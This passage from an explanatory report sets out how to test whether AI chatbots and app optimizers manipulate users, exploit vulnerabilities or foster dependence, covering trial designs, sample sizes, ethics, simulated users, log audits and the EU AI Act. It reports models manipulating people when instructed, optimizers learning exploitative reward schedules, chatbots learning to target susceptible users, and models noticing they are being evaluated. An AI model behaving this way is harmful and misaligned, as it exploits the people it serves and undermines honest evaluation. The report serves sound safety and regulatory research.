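| Topic | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. But the difference in how many people changed sides was small enough to be due to chance, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effect on people.

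Akbulut and colleagues also measured actions, such as whether people gave up part of their bonus for a cause. But each person had a single conversation, and the measurements came straight afterwards.

OpenAI tests for emotional reliance by scoring the model's replies. In a test described in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model checks whether replies break the company's policy on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The share that passed rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version. The test uses difficult cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the figures don't measure how often replies pass in typical conversations. In 2026, OpenAI reported tests in which simulated users hold extended conversations with the model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among the tests for users under 18.

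The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that such scores show only whether a model broke a policy, not whether its reply helped or harmed the user. A chatbot could also pass on every reply and still make someone dependent, for example by replying most warmly on evenings when they feel loneliest. Kirk and colleagues measured growing sadness at the end of conversations, which no single reply would have revealed.

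OpenAI also tests new models on real conversations with identifying details removed. The new model rewrites only the last reply. An older model wrote the earlier replies, so the test cannot show where the new model would have led the conversation.

### A trial for a video app

Suppose a regulator suspects that the commuter's video app has learned a harmful schedule. The app's optimizer decides which visits bring an excellent clip and which a mediocre one, and it has trained on usage records to make people open the app as often as possible later on. A trial could follow this timetable:

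| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Participants' phones record their normal use, and they say how much time they would like to spend on the app |
| Weeks 1–6 | Everyone opens the app four times a day when it notifies them, which makes 168 visits, and 42 of these bring an excellent clip |
| Week 7 | Everyone may open the app as often as they like |
| Week 8 | Participants take a devaluation test |
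| Weeks 9–16 | The researchers switch the app off |
| Week 17 | The researchers explain the schedules, show participants their own records and ask what they would choose |

For half the participants, the optimizer picks which 42 visits bring an excellent clip. Each person in the other group is paired with someone in the first group and gets the same 42 clips in random order. In week 7, both groups get clips in random order, so any difference in how often they open the app must come from what they learned earlier.

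The fixed number of visits keeps the total reward equal between the two groups. Otherwise people could miss some of the excellent clips, as players missed rewards in the two-square game. But the trial cannot detect harm caused by an optimizer making people visit more often. A second trial with unlimited visits could measure that harm, though the two groups would then receive different total rewards.

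Without the random-order group, the researchers could not tell whether people came back because of the schedule or because the clips were good. The study of lying assistants by Musaffar and colleagues had a similar problem. But a random order is also unpredictable, so both groups would be exposed to unpredictability. To test whether that alone keeps people coming back, the trial would need a third group that gets an excellent clip on every fourth visit.

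A chatbot's replies make no sense in random order, but a test can randomize when it uses a particular style. For example, if a companion chatbot has learned to be warmest after its user argues with a partner, the comparison group could get the same number of warm days at random. In any case, the comparison should be another conversation, so that both groups get the same format. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compares manipulative agents with a neutral one, whereas Akbulut and colleagues compared a chatbot with cards, which differed in format as well as content.

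### Testing for habit, and for what lasts

For the devaluation test, participants would also use a music app four times a day from week 1. In week 8, the researchers give participants every remaining clip from the video app to watch elsewhere and tell them that the app has nothing new. They use a short quiz to check that participants understood and a rating to check that they no longer want to open the video app. Both apps then open on a blank page for two days, for the same reason that experimenters disconnect the rat's lever.

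Suppose people in the random-order group open the music app ten times and the worthless video app four times, while people in the optimizer's group open them ten and eight times. The first group opens the video app 60% less often than the music app, and the second only 20% less often, which would suggest that the optimizer's schedule built a stronger habit. Finding no difference between the groups would be much weaker evidence against such an effect. De Wit and colleagues failed five times to produce such habits in people by training, so the test may miss habits that exist.

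Researchers use the eight weeks without the app to test whether its effects last. Once a week, participants report how much they miss it, how they slept and what they did with the time they would have spent on it. At the end, the researchers send one notification and reopen the app for a day. A response that has faded can come back quickly when rewards return, so a participant who hasn't thought about the app for a month may still be easy to win back.

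### Telling people the schedule

Experimenters would tell half of each group the rule at the start. People in the optimizer's group might read that a program times the best clips to make them open the app more, and that checking more often will not bring more of those clips. If the schedule then loses its effect, it depended on people not knowing the rule, and a company could remove much of the danger by publishing it. If the effect persists, the company would need to do more than publish the rule.

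Both results are plausible. Clear instructions helped many people plan in the circle game, but in the experiments by Bavard and colleagues, people who understood the task better relied more on misleading comparisons. The message must also give people information they can use. Saying that the app "personalizes content" wouldn't help them decide when to stop checking.

### Measuring what people endorse

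Time spent on the app cannot be the main outcome, because people also spend more time on things that are good for them. A better measure is unendorsed time:

unendorsed time = time spent − time the person would choose on reflection

To find the second number, the researchers show each participant a record of week 7 and explain both schedules in neutral language. The participant then chooses a daily limit for the next month, and the app enforces it, so the answer has consequences. Made-up results show how this works:

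| Order of clips | Minutes a day in week 7 | Minutes they would choose | Unendorsed minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the optimizer | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Random | 40 | 32 | 8 |

The optimizer's order increased total use by 10 minutes and unendorsed use by 12 minutes. A language course that increased both time spent and time chosen by 10 minutes would have left unendorsed use unchanged.

People may understate how much they want to watch because a low number sounds better. If both groups do this equally, the difference between them is unaffected. An optimizer that changes what people want is a harder problem, since they might then endorse the result. The trial therefore asks the same question before week 1 and after the eight-week break. The case for harm is strongest when people's week-7 use exceeds the amount they wanted in both answers. If it exceeds only the first, they may have discovered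 something they enjoy, or the schedule may have changed their standards, and the trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A clear result would be level 3 evidence of exploitation. For level 4, the trial would have to use the company's deployed system with its real users and show that training rather than a designer produced the schedule.

### Why a small group is hard to find

An optimizer may affect only a few people. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and the schedule raises their unendorsed time by one standard deviation, a standard measure of how much people differ from one another. The other 98% do not change. The average shift is then:

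0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02 standard deviations

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To compare the averages of two equal groups, this requires roughly:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (average shift)² = 15.7 ÷ (average shift)²

The 1.96 comes from the accepted rate of false alarms and the 0.84 from the desired chance of detection. For a shift of 0.02, the formula gives about 39,000 people per group.

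| Share of participants who are susceptible | Average shift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 16 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 63 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 39,000 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 157,000 |

If researchers could identify the susceptible people beforehand, 16 in each group would be enough. Each time the susceptible share halves, the trial must be four times as large. Even if the 10,101 people in the Google DeepMind study had been split into just two groups, the smallest average shift the study could have reliably detected would have been about 0.056, nearly three times the shift in this case. A trial of a few thousand people could therefore find no average effect even if one person in fifty suffered serious harm.

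Testing whether disclosure works takes even more people. If telling people the schedule removes the effect completely, showing this takes about twice as many in each of four groups, or more than 300,000 in total.

### Subgroups and extreme cases

Adjusting for people's phone use in the two weeks before the trial would reduce the number of participants needed. If that earlier use has a correlation of 0.8 with their later unendorsed time, the adjustment removes 64% of the variation between people and cuts the requirement from 39,000 to about 14,000 per group. Giving everyone both schedules in turn would normally reduce the number even further, but it works badly here because whatever people learned from the first schedule would carry over into the second.

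Researchers could also screen people with a questionnaire. Suppose it selects 10% of people, including 70% of those who are susceptible. Susceptible people would then make up 14% of those selected, and the trial would need about 800 participants per group. Finding these 1,600 participants would mean screening 16,000 people, but a questionnaire costs much less than a four-month trial. Planning scores would help little because they are only weakly linked to compulsive behaviour. If susceptible people were only 1.4 times as common among those selected as in the population, the trial would still need about 20,000 participants per group.

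If researchers run a trial on everyone and then search the results for a subgroup that changed, they may find one by chance. With 20 independent subgroups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The researchers could name the subgroups in advance and use a stricter standard for each. The stricter standard raises the number of susceptible people needed from 16 to about 30 per group, which is worthwhile if the right subgroup is on the list. They could also search half the data for subgroups that changed and test those subgroups on the other half.

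A trial can also count extreme users instead of comparing averages. Normally, about 2.3% of people would be more than two standard deviations above the average for unendorsed time. If 2% of users each shift by one standard deviation, that share rises to only 2.5%. Detecting the rise takes about 50,000 people per group, which is more than comparing averages takes. But if the same 2% shift by three standard deviations, counting extreme users takes about 1,750 people per group, while comparing averages takes more than 4,000. A good trial would plan both analyses in advance, because nobody knows whether the damage is moderate or severe.

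The system itself may be the best tool for finding susceptible users. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to recognize the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice. If a deployed system does something similar, its operator can use its records to identify the users it treats differently. The operator could then randomly choose half of those users to receive the ordinary treatment instead. If half of the targeted users are susceptible, the trial needs about 63 people per group instead of 39,000.

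### The ethics of recruiting vulnerable people

These calculations favour recruiting the people most likely to be hurt, such as those who already gamble heavily or can't stop checking their phones. Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers cannot justify causing real harm in an experiment. They invented the supplements and investment funds that their model promoted, and afterwards explained the deception to participants with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically when more is at stake.

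Explaining the study afterwards can correct a false belief about a made-up supplement, but it would not undo a habit that took six weeks to form, because a habit does not depend on belief. Researchers who train habits in vulnerable people would have to offer them help in breaking those habits, and the help might not work.

A safer design removes the suspected cause instead of adding it. The researchers recruit people who already use the app and give half of them clips in random order, while the other half continue as before. Nobody faces a greater risk than they had already chosen to take. The researchers would still need to watch for people in serious trouble and stop the trial early if the answer became clear. This design probably underestimates the harm, because habits and expectations learned before the trial would persist for a while in both groups.

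Consent is also difficult to obtain, because people in the undisclosed groups cannot agree to the exact schedule without learning it. They can agree to a trial in which a program may try to increase their use in ways that the researchers will explain later, but that warning might make them more wary. Excluding vulnerable people from all trials also has a drawback, because the companies' optimizers would still experiment on them without their consent.

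### Where simulated users differ from people

Simulated users would avoid most of these problems. They are cheap to run, and testing on them harms nobody. Whether they are good enough depends on how well they imitate people in the situations an optimizer would create.

A learner model is least accurate when people are undecided between similar options, which is also when an optimizer has the best chance of swaying them. *Using deep learning to predict human decisions* (Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz, 2022) fitted a neural network to the choices of 965 people in a game with four options whose payoffs drifted. The network predicted 72.3% of the choices of people it had not trained on, compared with 68.2% for a reward-learning model. A network given no information about rewards predicted 69.9%, which suggests that much of people's predictability comes from their tendency to follow patterns. Participants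 earned nothing for doing well, which may have encouraged this tendency. All the models did worse when the options were about equally good.

Models that assume stable habits of learning also seem to fit some vulnerable people worst. Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, compared a model with fixed settings, such as a constant learning rate, with a network that let these settings change during the game. They tested both on choices that Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had collected for their 2019 study. The network predicted the choices better, mainly because it was more accurate for people with bipolar disorder or depression. A safety test that used only the fixed model would therefore be least accurate for some of the users who most need protection.

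Centaur, released in 2025, is much more general. It is a large language model that researchers trained further on people's choices in many psychology experiments, so that it can take part in new experiments described in words. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* found that it did not behave like people when the better of two options changed halfway through a game. An optimizer that starts with generous rewards and then cuts them, as the adversary in the trust game did, creates this kind of change. Centaur might abandon such an optimizer sooner than people would, making it look harmless, or stay with it longer, making it look worse than it is.

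Ordinary language models can play users in conversation. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play four types of user, combining high or low expertise with high or low resistance to advice. They counted manipulative tactics the same way they had in the real policy conversations, so the simulated and real conversations can be compared directly.

| Gemini's instructions | Replies with a manipulative tactic, real people | Replies with a manipulative tactic, simulated users |
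|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Given only the goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulated users drew out more than twice as many manipulative replies, probably because they behaved differently in conversation. They still got the order right, so they could help show which of two systems is more manipulative, but not how manipulative either would be in use. The tested model may also notice that the users are simulated. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra lists the model's awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of its alignment tests.

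None of these substitutes experiences the weeks between visits. A language model can be told that three weeks have passed, but it hasn't lost sleep or formed a habit in that time. Simulated users are most useful for finding schedules that might exploit people. Dezfouli and colleagues, for example, trained their adversary on a network before testing it on people. To learn whether a schedule does exploit people, researchers still have to try it on them or study those already exposed to it.

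### Searching behaviour logs for steering

A company's records cover millions of people who already live with its system, so detecting steering from those records alone would be convenient. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 proposal by George, Iyer and colleagues, describes a way to do this.

Their method fits a recurrent network with only four units to a person's choices and rewards, then calculates where the network would settle if the person kept choosing one option and never got a reward. In a two-option game, this resting point was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 when an adversary steered the player. If these numbers are log odds of choosing the unrewarded option again, the probability rose from 44% to 75%, so steered players would tend to stay with an option even when it repeatedly gave no reward. An auditor would calculate the resting point for each user and flag those who had drifted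 outside the normal range.

The abstract appears on the International Conference on Machine Learning website with no workshop or track listed, and it does not give the source of its data. Its two games, a choice between two options and a test of holding back a response, are the same kinds as the first two that Dezfouli and colleagues used. In both, the researchers know exactly what counts as a reward and when an adversary was at work. By contrast, a video app's records show that someone watched a clip to the end, but not whether they enjoyed it.

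George and colleagues also report that a person's resting point before any steering predicts how susceptible they are, with a correlation of −0.60. If this holds up, it could provide the screening test that a small trial needs, though it would be just as useful to an optimizer looking for people to target. But if susceptibility means how far someone moved from their starting point, measurement error alone would produce part of the correlation, because a person whose first measurement was too low by chance will seem to have risen on the second.

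The abstract gives no false-alarm rate, and this matters a great deal when few people are being steered. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, 1,000 of whom it steers. The audit flags 90% of the steered users and 5% of the rest:

correct flags = 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

false flags = 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950

Only about 15% of the flagged users were steered; the rest were false positives. The same problem arises when OpenAI looks for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. It also warns that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate test may flag more people without it than with it.

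Drift can also have innocent causes. A user may have a new job, or the app's clips may have improved. An audit of one person's records cannot separate these causes from steering, but a comparison group can. If the company gives some users a random schedule, about 5% of them will still be flagged, compared with 5.85% of the users in the example. An innocent cause that affects both groups equally would not produce this difference. Detecting the difference takes about 11,000 people per group.

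### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act would require

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans two relevant kinds of AI system. The first uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The second exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both bans apply only where the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

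Both bans can apply to a system that distorts behaviour even if that was not its objective, so a regulator would not always have to show that anyone at the company wanted users to lose control. But the first ban may not cover a reward schedule that a program found by trial and error. Users see every reward, so the technique is not obviously subliminal, and a search that nobody directed towards manipulation may not count as "purposefully" manipulative. The second ban does not contain that word, but it covers only certain vulnerabilities. It could protect a child, or an adult whose gambling disorder counted as a disability. Someone whose only vulnerability is learning too much from good surprises would probably have to rely on the first ban.

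The trial described above would supply much of the proof:

| What a regulator would have to show | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|
| The system used a prohibited technique, or exploited a protected vulnerability | The training objective, and records of what the system showed to whom |
| It materially distorted behaviour | A difference from users who got the same rewards in random order |
| People could not make an informed decision | A smaller effect among users who knew the schedule |
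| Significant harm followed or was likely | Lost sleep, money or relationships, measured during the trial and after access ended |

Unendorsed time would help show that a system causes significant harm, but it would not be enough on its own. Losing twelve unwanted minutes a day may not significantly harm any one person, even if ten million people lose them. The average could also hide a few people who lose five hours a day, which would be much easier to call significant harm.

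The company holds nearly all of this evidence. It has records of what each user saw and did, knows the objective its system trained on, and can assign users to different schedules. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that little is known about how chatbots behave when hundreds of millions of people use them, apart from a few public reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside researchers can ask volunteers to share their records, but people who agree may differ from those who are in trouble.

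An operator could run the comparison without handing over anyone's conversations. On a service with 100 million users, two groups of 39,000 would include less than 0.1% of users. The regulator would need to approve the outcome measure beforehand, check the code that assigns people to groups, and receive the results whether or not they suited the operator.
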